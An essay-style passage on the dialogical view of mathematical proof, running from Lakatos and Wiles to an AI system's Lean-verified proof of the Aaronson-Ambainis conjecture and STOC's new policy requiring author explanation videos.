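In mathematics, unlike in Allen's dialogue, nobody has final authority over whether a step is valid. In *A dialogical conception of explanation in mathematical proofs* (2018), Dutilh Novaes describes a proof as discourse for a particular audience, meant to achieve "explanatory persuasion". It should convince readers that the theorem is true and help them see why. How well a proof explains its theorem depends on who reads it.

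She thinks real mathematicians play both parts. In an abstract for a talk at the Collège de France, she gives peer review as an example and lists Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem among her case studies. A referee's questions in 1993 exposed a gap in Wiles's first version, and he repaired it the next year with Richard Taylor. Another case is Shinichi Mochizuki's purported proof of the ABC conjecture, a statement about whole numbers. Many specialists could not follow his argument.

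Lakatos gave critics a larger role. In his *Proofs and Refutations*, counterexamples change the theorem and its concepts as well as the proof. One of his examples is the claim that for any solid with flat faces, corners minus edges plus faces equals 2. This is true of a cube (8 − 12 + 6), but a solid shaped like a picture frame gives 0. Mathematicians then have to decide whether to reject the claim or define such solids more narrowly. Frigg, Alexander and colleagues, in *Proofs and Research Programmes* (2025), say that Lakatos was interested in how concepts develop, whereas Dutilh Novaes's account is primarily about human agents and their interactions.

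An AI system's proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture challenges that emphasis. The conjecture implies that quantum computers can't answer yes-or-no questions about most random inputs with exponentially fewer reads of the data than ordinary computers need. The Quantum Insider reported in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (November 2026) that a research system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence found the proof on the third day of a run. The proof is correct. Scott Aaronson, one of the two computer scientists the conjecture is named after, wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November 2026) that it has a certificate from Lean, a widely used proof checker, and that human experts have gone through it and understood it.

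Dutilh Novaes has not applied her account to this proof in any available work, but it helps to separate Lean's role from the experts'. Lean tests every step against fixed rules and rejects the proof if any step fails. It does this part of Skeptic's job better than people, who can get tired, defer to famous authors or let a step pass because the conclusion is believable. It is close to the Skeptic in French's formal game, who only asks for grounds.

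A proof checker does only part of the job of scrutinizing a proof. When a step fails, it reports the failure but doesn't provide a counterexample. It also can't check whether the formal statement captures what mathematicians meant by the conjecture, so somebody has to compare the two. And although it requires detail, a formal proof may spell out thousands of tiny steps without helping a reader understand why the theorem is true.

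Dutilh Novaes's account makes explanation one of the aims of a proof, which implies that clear steps still matter when a proof checker can catch the mistakes. On that view, Lean's certificate gave mathematicians every reason to believe the theorem, but the proof explained it only when experts understood the proof. How much credit the AI system deserves for that explanation depends on how readable its proof was. If the experts had to work out the main ideas themselves, they did some of Prover's job as well as Skeptic's.

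STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, allows authors to use AI but now requires each submission to include a video in which an author explains the work. Its program committee writes in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them.

The video rule makes sense on Dutilh Novaes's account because it requires a person who can explain the proof to an audience. But a video is a weak test of this, since nobody can interrupt it to ask why a step holds, and an author could read out an explanation that an AI wrote. Answers to live questions would be much harder to fake, but fifteen minutes of questions for each submission would take more than 400 hours. The conference's public list showed 1,665 submissions in November 2026, about twice as many as in each of the two previous years.
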